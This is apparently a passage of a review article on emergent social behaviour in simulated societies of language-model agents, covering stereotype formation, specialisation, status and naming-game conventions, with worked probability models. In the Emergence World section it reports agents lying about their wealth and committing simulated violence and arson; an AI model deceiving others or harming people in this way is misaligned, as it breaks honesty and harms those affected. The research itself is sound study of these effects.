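# Emergent social behaviour and stereotype formation in societies of AI agents

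## What is a society of AI agents, and what would count as a stereotype in one?

An agent society is a set of AI agents that observe and respond to one another repeatedly in a shared environment, such as a points game, a simulated office or an online forum. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which is trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares societies ranging from 25 agents in a simulated town to about 2.6 million on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents.

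Many systems have several agents but are not societies in this sense. A company might have one agent write code and another review it, with fixed rules for who sends what to whom. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such teams, where the designer assigns the structure and wants to know how well it performs, from open-ended settings, where the researcher wants to know what overall structure emerges from local interactions. Agent societies are open-ended. They also appeal to social scientists, who can read every message and so follow a social pattern as it forms.

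### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing afterwards. Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent. That software holds a prompt (the standing instructions), a memory (a stored record of earlier events) and often a persona (an identity such as "a 45-year-old nurse"). Many designs add a reflection step, which *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the agent writing notes on what has happened and the software storing them for later use.

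In each round, the software combines the prompt, the persona, some of the memory and the latest observations into a single input. The model then generates text, usually a little reasoning followed by an action, such as sending a message, choosing a partner or picking an option. The software carries out the action, records the result and copies any message into each recipient's input.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows the cycle in a simulated office. Each agent is known by a number. The software assigns every agent a random task, which has an 80% chance of success whoever performs it. After the software announces the outcomes, the agents send messages to one colleague, a small group or everyone, and these messages arrive in the next round. A remark about a colleague in round three is therefore part of the information its readers have in round four.

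The model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced, normally stay fixed during a run, although *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) points to newer work that trains agents inside simulated societies. When the weights are fixed, anything an agent "learns" during a run must be in the text it reads, so deleting that text returns the agent to its starting state. A researcher can also search the record for the events or remarks behind a bias, but finding them does not show how much each one influenced the model's answer.

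Agents with the same weights and the same prompt can still come to behave differently, because models usually choose their words partly at random and tasks succeed or fail partly at random. After one round the agents' histories may already differ, and those histories feed into the next round. Reflection could make a chance difference last. For example, two failed deliveries might be summarised in a note that person_4 is unsuited to physical work, and later rounds would include the note but not the deliveries it was based on.

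### Stereotypes, biases and norms

A *stereotype* is a generalised belief about a group or a fixed type of person that someone applies to individuals regardless of their own record. A customer who assumes, without asking, that an elderly shop assistant cannot explain a smartphone is applying one. Stereotypes last partly because they save effort. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* treats them as rules of thumb for deciding whom to cooperate with when people lack the information or capacity to judge each individual.

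For an agent, "belief" is shorthand for a regularity in what it writes and chooses, with no claim about an inner life. The clause about a person's own record matters more. An agent that avoids a partner who has failed five times is responding to that partner's record. If it then avoids an untested newcomer who has the same group label, it shows a stereotype. Guo and Xu's office has only numbered individuals and no groups, so it can show whether agents sort their colleagues into fixed types such as "the caring one", which is a looser sense of "stereotype".

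An *inherited bias* is one that the model acquired in training, before any interaction. Giving an agent a persona easily brings out such biases. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) records 506 cases across 17 domains of everyday activity, from housework to government services. Agents with the same assigned social identity often made similar choices in unrelated situations, as though the group were uniform. In one scenario, only a quarter of the personas from one ideological group completed the census online, while every persona from the other ideological groups did.

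An *emergent bias* is absent at the start and arises from experience or interaction during a run. For example, someone new in town has a good dinner at one of two equally good restaurants, keeps going back, and after a year is sure the other is worse. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models developed such biases about invented groups that did not differ. Retelling can have a similar effect in people. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* describes an experiment in which volunteers tried to learn randomly assigned traits of imaginary aliens. What each volunteer recalled became the next one's study material, though none of them knew they were part of a chain. After several handovers, the random traits had become organised by the aliens' shape and colour.

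A *convention* is an arbitrary choice that people follow because everyone else does, such as driving on the left. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave. People often enforce norms through approval or reproach, such as objecting when someone jumps a queue. The two overlap, since people who break a convention usually face some reproach once it is old enough, but a group can share a convention without anyone thinking they ought to follow it.

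*In-group favouritism* means giving more trust or resources to members of one's own group than to others, as when a football supporter offers a lift to a stranger wearing their team's scarf but not to one wearing a rival team's.

*Socialisation* is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from taking part in a society. For example, a person who moves to another city may pick up local turns of phrase and still use them years after leaving. For agents, Li and colleagues count only adaptation caused by sustained interaction, not drift that an agent would show by itself or changes that come from outside the society. An agent whose posts change over a month may therefore not have been socialised, since it may have drifted. Mirroring a partner's tone for one exchange does not count either, because the change does not last.

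### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have a standard model that describes stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) bases these on what people want to know when they meet a stranger. Warmth reflects whether the stranger seems to mean them well or ill, and competence reflects whether the stranger seems able to act on that intent. People in nine samples rated groups defined by gender, ethnicity, race, class, age and disability. Many of the stereotypes were mixed, flattering on one dimension and unflattering on the other, whereas older theories of prejudice had predicted plain dislike.

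| Stereotype | Usual emotion | Example from Fiske and colleagues | Job in Guo and Xu's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | The middle class | Data scientist |
| Warm, not competent | Pity | Elderly people | Rehabilitation counsellor |
| Competent, not warm | Envy | Career women | Manager |
| Neither | Contempt | Welfare recipients | Janitor, truck driver |

The model also predicts that people will see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. Fiske and colleagues suggest that observers may read a group's position as evidence of its character, so that people in low-status jobs come to look incapable. If the same inference appears in language models' output, an agent society that happens to push one group into unskilled work will also produce a stereotype of that group as incapable.

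Guo and Xu used the map to sort jobs into four types, shown in the last column of the table. They class data scientists as warm, which is not an obvious choice, and any result based on the four types depends on choices like this.

### Tajfel's minimal groups

Henri Tajfel, a psychologist, showed how little it takes to produce in-group favouritism in his 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, or said whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters told each boy privately that he belonged to a group, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group, but they had actually assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, choosing from a printed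 table of possible splits. He knew only the recipients' code numbers and groups, and he never awarded anything to himself.

The boys mostly split points evenly between two members of the same group, but favoured a member of their own group over an outsider. Lumen Learning's social psychology course gives the example of a boy who awards 8 points to a member of his own group and 3 to an outsider when he could have given 13 to each. His choice loses his fellow member 5 points and the outsider 10, but puts his own group ahead. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that maximising the difference between groups influenced choices more than maximising the gain to one's own group, although fairness was also a strong influence. The favouritism persisted even when the experimenters announced that they had formed the groups at random.

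Critics have long suspected that the boys did what they thought the situation called for. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants, when questioned afterwards, shared no common idea of the proper way to behave, and that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis. They added that the suspicion would not explain the main result, since a hint about groups could as easily have prompted fair division. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues instead that the task says little about allocation outside the laboratory, because it removes merit, need and past dealings, the grounds on which people usually share things out. The effect itself has held up well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries examined, though its strength varied.

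The design is attractive for agent research because a label is easy to write into a prompt. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), for instance, puts eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups for ten rounds of point allocation. The old suspicion is stronger here, because the prompt is the agent's whole situation and the model's training text may well include descriptions of Tajfel's experiment.

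### Measuring how evenly a group is spread

Suppose that an office has the four job types in the table and that a researcher wants to know how far one group is concentrated in some of them. Entropy puts a number on this. If pᵢ is the share of the group in job type i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where a job type with nobody in it contributes zero. One can read H roughly as the number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to find out which type of job a member has. With a quarter of the group in each type, two questions always suffice, and H is 2 bits. With everyone in one type there is nothing to ask, and H is 0. A group with half its members in one type, a quarter in another and an eighth in each of the remaining two has an entropy of 1.75 bits.

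Dividing the entropy by its maximum, here 2 bits, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which can be compared across offices with different numbers of job types. Guo and Xu apply it to the ratings that agents give one another. They multiply the proportion of ratings that agree by one minus the normalised entropy, so the score is high only when the agents agree and their ratings are concentrated. Entropy doesn't measure which jobs the agents hold, so a group made up entirely of managers and a group of only janitors both have an entropy of 0.

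### Three checks for an emergent bias

To call a bias emergent, an experimenter has to show that the agents did not start with it and that it did not arise by chance. The obvious precaution is to give all agents identical starting conditions: the same model, the same prompt, the same odds of success and meaningless labels. Guo and Xu used numbers as labels for that reason. Even a number may carry associations (person_1 might suggest a leader), so it helps to swap the labels between runs, or to measure the bias before the agents interact. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) includes such a measurement, scoring how six models treat different demographic groups before any long-term interaction.

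The result must also exceed a chance baseline, the value that the measure would take if agents acted at random. This is easy to get wrong with small groups. If four workers are placed at random in four job types, only 24 of the 256 equally likely arrangements put one worker in each type, and the average entropy is about 1.32 bits. A researcher who compared an observed 1.3 bits with the maximum of 2 would mistake the effect of a small sample for segregation. With forty workers, random placement averages more than 1.9 bits, and the problem nearly disappears.

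A simulation can supply the baseline directly. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated a learner that began with equal expectations of four groups, all of which helped it 90% of the time. They also simulated a chooser that picked groups at random. The random chooser spread its contacts evenly and ended with more accurate estimates, so the learner's false impressions came from how it chose groups.

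Finally, the content of an emergent bias should differ from run to run. An inherited bias pushes the same agents towards the same jobs every time, while one that grows out of early chance events should favour person_2 in one run and person_5 in the next. In a single run of Guo and Xu's office, particular agents became strongly associated with particular jobs (scores of 0.8 to 1.0), but pooled across runs the associations were nearly uniform. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbered names with descriptions of age, gender and appearance, the pooled scores stayed uneven, from 0.06 to 0.52, and followed familiar social stereotypes.

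That comparison is good evidence against inheritance in the numbered office, but not against luck. Random task assignment also gives each agent a lopsided history in any one run that evens out over many, so content that varies between runs must also be compared with the chance baseline. The check can also be too strict, because if conversation among agents magnifies a slight preference the model already had, the same bias will appear in every run even though it would never have grown that large without the interaction.

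## What do agents do when they are placed in a simulated world together?

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known agent society, Smallville, a town of 25 agents in a simple video game. The agents ran on an early version of ChatGPT, now far out of date, but many later simulations build on Smallville's design.

### A party in Smallville

Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. A pharmacist's, for instance, named his wife and son and listed the neighbours he knew. The software split the biography into separate memories and then added everything the agent did or saw to a running list, the memory stream. The list soon grew too long for the model to read, so the software scored each memory and put only the top ones in the prompt:

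score = recency + importance + relevance

The software rescales recency, importance and relevance to lie between 0 and 1. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance when the memory is formed, and it gave tidying a room 2 out of 10 and asking someone on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation.

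Agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day, when enough important events had built up. The model generated three questions about the latest 100 records, and later reflections could build on its conclusions. The model also outlined each day and then broke the plan into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the town's café from 5 to 7 p.m. She invited friends and customers as she met them, and spent the afternoon before the party decorating. A regular customer, Maria, agreed to help. That night Maria invited her crush, Klaus, and both were among the five guests who came.

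By the end of two game days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, counting Isabella. Park and colleagues checked each agent's answer against its memory stream to confirm that it had really heard the news. Of the seven invited agents who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, while four expressed interest but had never planned to go. News of another agent's candidacy for mayor reached eight agents. Of the town's 300 possible pairs of agents, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs).

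The researchers had specified the party's time and place, Maria's crush, the candidacy and the existing friendships. The agents then invited others, decorated and attended. This took a fair amount of coordination, but a single two-day run cannot show how often agents would manage to hold such a party. Smallville also cannot show that experience makes agents different, because their biographies differed from the start.

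The simulation showed a hint of social influence. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely refused. When asked later, she said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the training that makes chatbots polite also made these agents too cooperative. If so, the news may have spread more easily than it would among people.

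### Jobs, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) placed agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things. Runs with over 1,000 agents overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive, so the largest society they analysed had 500.

Their experiment on jobs comes closest to giving all agents the same start. Thirty agents in one village had the same traits and the same goal of creating an efficient community. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the software showed each agent what others were doing and prompted it to set a subgoal. Another model then used each agent's recent subgoals to label that agent's role. Within 20 minutes the village had farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths, most of whom kept their roles. When the researchers removed the module that tracks other agents, the roles became very similar and did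 not last.

Nobody assigned these roles, but the prompt encouraged them. It included an instruction to keep the current subgoal unless it had been achieved, which favours lasting roles. The agents' starting memories also gave the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which suggested particular jobs. The removal test is better evidence because it suggests that agents specialised partly in response to one another. The role names are loose. One "engineer" had subgoals entirely about farming, and Ahn and colleagues accept that "farmer" would have fitted as well. Guo and Xu used a simulated office to study whether colleagues come to judge one another by such roles.

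The researchers left less to the agents in the tax experiment. They wrote a constitution with a 20% tax, set up a voting system and signalled to 25 agents when to put goods in a community chest. The agents paid about 20% without any police to enforce it. When three more agents campaigned against the tax, voters in one run cut the rate to 5–10%, and payments then fell to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed level despite the campaign, so the written rule affected payments more than the campaigners' opinions did. The 5–10% figure was already in a campaigner's prompt, so the voters did not work it out themselves.

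Prompts told 20 "priests" in the 500-agent society to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. But Ahn and colleagues counted any agent that used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, and never removed an agent from the count. Even an agent that declined an invitation by naming the religion would have counted. The result therefore shows that the topic spread, but doesn't establish that agents adopted the belief. The towns also took up different topics that nobody had assigned, with environmental projects popular in one and pranks in another. However, the agents had randomly generated personalities, so in a single run the difference could come from which agents happened to live in each town.

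### How identical agents become different

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten nearly identical agents on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares. The agents ran on the same small model with no persona, memories or task, and differed only in name and position. At each step, an agent wrote a message to anyone within five squares, rewrote its memory as a summary of the situation, and moved one square or stayed put.

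The agents soon began discussing caves, hills and treasure, none of which existed. These inventions and hashtags such as "#cooperation" spread among agents within reach of one another. The researchers also gave the agents a Myers-Briggs test, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine agents had the same type and the tenth agent's type differed by one letter. After 100 steps, the group had five types.

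The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the initial answers were close to the midpoint on three of the test's four scales, where a small shift could change an agent's type. The more informative result is that, over ten runs at each setting, agents that could communicate developed more types than agents that could not. The isolated agents did not all end up the same either, so communication added to differences that random wording and different positions were already producing.

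One agent's record shows how a small difference grows. At step 1, its memory contained a note that it had no specific goal. At step 10 it wrote to its neighbours about finding a hidden treasure, and at step 16 it remarked that some trees formed a pattern like a map. By step 100 its memory described an alliance of ten agents searching for the treasure, with regular check-ins and rotating leaders. Once an invention was in a summary, it was treated the same as a real observation. The model probably drew the treasure hunt, a stock adventure plot, from its training text.

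A bag of coloured balls gives a simple model of the process. Start with one red ball and one blue, draw one at random, and put it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red draw raises it to 3/4. Over many draws, the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends largely on the early draws. If the colours are topics and each draw is a message that the agent will later reread, ten identical agents will end up with ten different mixtures. Smallville's scoring rule also tends to reinforce earlier topics, because retrieving a memory makes it recent again.

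Contact between agents can make them more alike or more different. Agents that read the same messages draw on the same material, so they grow more alike, as the spread of hashtags illustrates. But an agent that has been told to help the village and sees five others farming has a reason to go mining instead.

Agents in the same society can become more alike in some ways while remaining distinct in others. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents' messages converged on a few themes, but their memories remained distinct. In one run, a single agent kept leaving the crowded bar to make room for others, though one case is weak evidence that such roles form regularly. Agents also tended to gather before entering the bar, but not when the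 researchers replaced it with a library, so some of their sociability probably came from what the model had learned about bars.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and found a similar split between public and private text. Over roughly the first six weeks, the agents' unprompted writing became easier to tell apart, while their conversation stayed much alike. However, the six agents ran on four different models, and the researchers rewrote the prompts along the way, so experience alone cannot explain the differences.

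Identical agents can also fail to take on different roles when doing so would help them. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap", in which copies of one model need to divide up a task but have no way to settle who does what. When researchers removed the role instructions from teams solving mathematics problems in *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 85%. The revised prompt also asked every agent for its best answer, which must account for some of the rise. Even so, the contrast with Project Sid suggests that identical agents need time and a view of what the others are doing before they specialise. *TerraLingua* (2026), which gives its agents fixed personality traits, describes sustaining varied behaviour as a recurring challenge for agent societies.

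### Running the same world again

Most of these results come from one or a few runs. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, argue that such findings are anecdotes until someone repeats them. They ran the same world ten times with 50 agents. The agents had personas but no goals, and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

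In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then kept a few lasting partners. In any given hour, a pair in contact had about a 57% chance of falling silent and a 4% chance of becoming a lasting pair (defined as one in contact for at least seven hours in a row). Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than chance would predict even after accounting for some agents being more sociable. With other models or other sets of personas, however, pairs did not recur more often than chance and sociability would predict. Similarity in personality barely predicted which pairs would last. Pairs whose first exchanges had a similar and unusually strong emotional tone were about a quarter more likely than average to last.

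Alisch and colleagues then gave some agents the persona another agent had started with, and gave others the memory another agent had written during a run. Either swap moved behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memory had slightly more effect. This is the most direct evidence so far that differences in stored text can produce lasting differences in behaviour.

The choice of model can matter even more. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Every town had the same job descriptions, resources and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Agents could pass laws by vote, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

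| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Stable government and no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Some government, with crime rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no votes or coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Heavy voting with little agreement; crime rose, then levelled off |

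Each town had broadly the same outcome every time it was run, although the published figures come from a single run per town. An outcome that recurs with one model but changes with another suggests tendencies that the agents acquired in training. Findings from a town whose agents all use one model, such as Smallville, may therefore not hold for agents in general.

The agents' behaviour also seemed to depend on which other agents they lived with. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the better-behaved majority. But the all-Grok town collapsed within days and the mixed town had only three Grok agents, so the two figures come from very different circumstances. How well a town appears to behave also depends on what is measured. The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most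 confirmed lies, including 18 cases of agents claiming to be poor while holding unspent credits.

### Who leads and who defers

Some simulated societies also develop differences in status, the standing that others grant to a member. In OpenLife, one agent became the hub that others addressed most, another addressed others most often, and a third stayed on the margins. The researchers had launched the hub first, which gave it a head start.

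*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied leadership in a simulated village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. The agents settled into a stable division of labour, and some gained much more influence than others over who did what. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals, and found that agents that made more proposals had more authority. Talking more or accumulating more wealth made no reliable difference. The link between proposals and authority may be partly arithmetic, since an agent that makes more proposals has more for others to adopt.

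The village was also divided by family. Under one set of conditions, 6.9% of proposals crossed between the two families, compared with 34.2% that stayed within one. But Ji and colleagues had created the families and designed the agents to pass each decision through stages of emotion, moral judgement and social identity. The simulation therefore shows how agents behave when they are given families, but it cannot show that they would form clans unaided.

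*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) assigned status to models in a paired task rather than a simulated world. Two copies of a model rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. When the prompt called one a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior did so in 24%. The copies were equally capable and had no record of each other's accuracy, so the labels alone produced the gap.

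When Barkett paired two models of different ability, seniority labels produced a hierarchy only if the stronger model was labelled senior. In that case, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials and the stronger in 37%. When Barkett labelled the weaker model senior instead, both deferred about 75% of the time.

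## How does a group of agents settle on a convention, and why can it prefer one that no member prefers?

Researchers use the naming game to watch a convention form from the beginning, because a simulated town has too much going on to show exactly how one agent's choice affects the next. The game has no jobs, maps or personalities. Agents meet in pairs, each picks a word, and both score points if they pick the same one. The whole group usually ends up using a single word, without a leader or a vote.

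### The naming game, move by move

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language-model agents, usually 24 at a time. Each game has four steps:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a shared list without seeing the other's choice. The "words" were usually single letters.
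3. If the choices match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The software shows each agent what both chose and adds the result to its memory, which holds its last five games.

The software then picks another pair and repeats the process. It shuffles the list of words before every choice, so agents could not reach a convention by always picking the first word. Each agent gives its choice before its reasons, so the wording of the reasons cannot influence the choice.

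The prompt describes 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks what Player 1 should pick, without mentioning a group. An agent that has met five different partners therefore reads its memory as five rounds against the same Player 2. Agents earn points for matching their partner, with no reward for agreement across the group.

The points explain why agents try to match at all. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that the experimenters supplied this incentive, and that such rewards were already known to produce conventions. On this view, the experiment shows that language models can sustain a convention when rewarded for it, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the rewards, and in the run it illustrates, 24 GPT-4o agents still moved towards one of several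 equivalent labels. Points may therefore not be essential, although one run is weak evidence.

### Agreement, and a favourite letter

Ashery and colleagues used three versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. With every model, groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters agreed on one. All but the Llama 2 groups agreed by round 15, where a round contains as many games as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds, and groups choosing from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

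Language models also agree faster than the simple simulated agents of earlier research. In the earlier simulations, one agent says a word to another. If the listener knows the word, both agents forget all their other words, and if not, the listener adds it to its list. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that these simple agents took a median of 2,076 games to agree. The fastest language model needed about a twenty-eighth as many games, and the slowest, Qwen2.5-7B, needed about half as many, though it reached agreement in only two of its three runs. Language models are probably faster partly because they tend to drop a word after one failure, whereas the simple agents keep it.

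Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all ten were equally good and each should have won about a tenth of the runs. Individual preferences can explain some of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly picked "A" in their first game, and the groups settled on "A" too.

That explanation fails for the letters Q and M. The researchers asked each model for its first choice thousands of times, each time with an empty memory, and then ran 40 groups on each model.

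| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3's first choices even favoured Q slightly, yet M won every time. The researchers call this a collective bias, a tendency for the group to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' first preferences would explain.

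The evidence is much weaker for Claude, whose 26 to 14 split could easily be luck. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The result also depends on which options the agents are offered. When Ashery and colleagues offered Llama 3 the letters F and J instead, F won 24 of 40 runs, which is also well within the range of chance. But X beat Y in all 40 runs, and "Alice" beat "Bob" in all 40.

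### A preference that appears after a mismatch

To find where the bias came from, the researchers looked at how Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M in their first three games. The agents repeated their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched to their partner's letter after 97.3% of mismatches. These habits were much the same for both letters, and in the second game the agents still chose M only 48.7% of the time.

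By the third game the figure was 56.3%. In the eight histories that Ashery and colleagues list for that game, nearly four-fifths of the extra preference for M came from agents that had just had two mismatches in a row. Such an agent had played one letter, switched to its partner's, and then met a partner that played the letter it had just given up. This history favours neither letter, but Llama 3.1 did not choose evenly between them. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

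A simplified example shows how such a lean can take over a group. Suppose there are two words, A and B, and agents remember only their last game. With an empty memory, they choose A half the time. After a match they repeat the word. After a mismatch they choose A with probability *m*, which is 60% here. If everyone plays one game per round and a share *x* of agents say A in this round, the share in the next round is on average

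x′ = x² + 2x(1 − x)m

The first term covers pairs in which both agents said A, and both will say it again. The second covers mismatched pairs, whose members choose A with probability *m*. Rearranging gives

x′ = x + (2m − 1) · x(1 − x)

With *m* at 60%, the share of A rises from 50% in the first round to 55% in the second. It reaches 74% after five rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Each mismatch turns a few agents towards A, which makes A a likelier match for everyone else. With *m* at exactly 50%, the second term is zero, and only chance can move the group towards either word.

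These agents have the lean before the game starts, but testing one then would show no preference because the lean appears only after a mismatch. In the real experiment too, "no member prefers M" means that no member prefers it with an empty memory. Part of the bias, the model's way of breaking ties, comes from training. Interaction creates the mismatches that trigger the lean and then multiplies its effect.

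Ashery and colleagues checked whether the collective bias came from the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and act as a chatbot. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 without that stage, using two meaningless six-character strings that it chose almost equally often at first (50.6% to 49.4%). By the second game, the split was already 63.0% to 37.0%, so chatbot training isn't needed to produce the bias. Llama 3 groups also showed collective biases with random strings and with two differently worded prompts. These results are evidence against an explanation based on particular letters or phrases, but they don't address the separate objection that the models may recognise the game itself.

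### Groups that strengthen, create or reverse a preference

Calling a language model for every choice is slow and expensive, which limits the size of the groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a way around this for games with two words. One past game can have four results, because the agent and its partner each have two choices. A memory of up to five games can therefore take

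1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different forms. The researchers turned each one into a prompt and recorded the probability that the model would answer with each word. The resulting list of probabilities is the model's policy. Simulated agents could then look up their choices in the list, which made groups of many thousands practical.

In the 2025 preprint of the study, Flint and colleagues compared such a policy with answers that the model Phi-4 wrote. The two differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as chance alone would produce at their significance threshold. Simulated and live groups also showed similar biases.

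Researchers extracted policies from Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B for eleven pairs of words, including "her" and "his", "old" and "young", and "Black" and "White". They then ran 1,000 groups of 24 agents for each model and pair. The groups' choices differed from the individual agents' first choices in three ways, all of which occurred with both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

| Effect of interaction | Word pair | A single agent's first choice | The group's usual choice |
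|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | American, Mexican | Leans to "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
| Creation | White, African | No preference | "African" |
| Reversal | straight, gay | Leans to "straight" | "gay" |

The older simulated agents, when given a fixed preference for one word, can only amplify it. A group can create a preference its members lack, or reverse one they have, only if the agents' preferences change with what they remember. The simplified example produces a reversal if agents instead start by choosing A only 45% of the time but still lean to A after a mismatch. The two words are then almost equally common after one round, and A has 98% after twenty.

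The size of the effect varied widely between models, and its direction could vary too. For every word pair, Llama 3.1 groups settled on the same word in nearly every run, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild biases. Single agents on all four models chose between "her" and "his" in nearly the same proportions, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups tended to settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". Testing a single agent's first choice would not have predicted this split, but testing its full policy would have, since the simulations used nothing else.

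### Why larger groups become predictable

In a small group, chance can outweigh a bias toward one convention. If the first few games happen to produce matches on B, most agents may soon have only B in their memories, and the group settles on B. In a large group, a few lucky early games don't decide the outcome because they are a small share of all the games being played.

The simplified example allows an exact calculation. Suppose that pairs now play one after another, and that half of the agents are about to say A. A match changes nothing. After a mismatch, both agents choose A next with probability *m*², and both choose B with probability (1 − *m*)². The number of agents about to say A therefore moves up and down at random, with more steps up than down, until it reaches zero or the whole group. For a group of *N* agents, the chance that A wins is

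P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − m)/m)ᴺ)

| Agents in the group | A wins if m is 51% | A wins if m is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 69% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 24 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A lean of one percentage point toward one option barely affects the outcome in a group of ten agents but decides it in a group of a thousand. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with real policies. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

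For every model and word pair, the favoured word won more often as groups grew, and above some size it won every time the group reached agreement. That size was 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Differences in the strength of the lean could produce a range this wide. In the simplified example, A loses fewer than one run in 1,000 with 18 or more agents if *m* is 60%, but this takes more than about 8,600 agents if *m* is 50.02%. Whether a group reverses its members' preference can also depend on its size. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of at least six favoured "gay".

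To explain the outcome in very large groups, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field analysis, a method from physics that ignores individual encounters and follows averages. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in form *k*, one of the 1,365 possible forms. It changes at the rate

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

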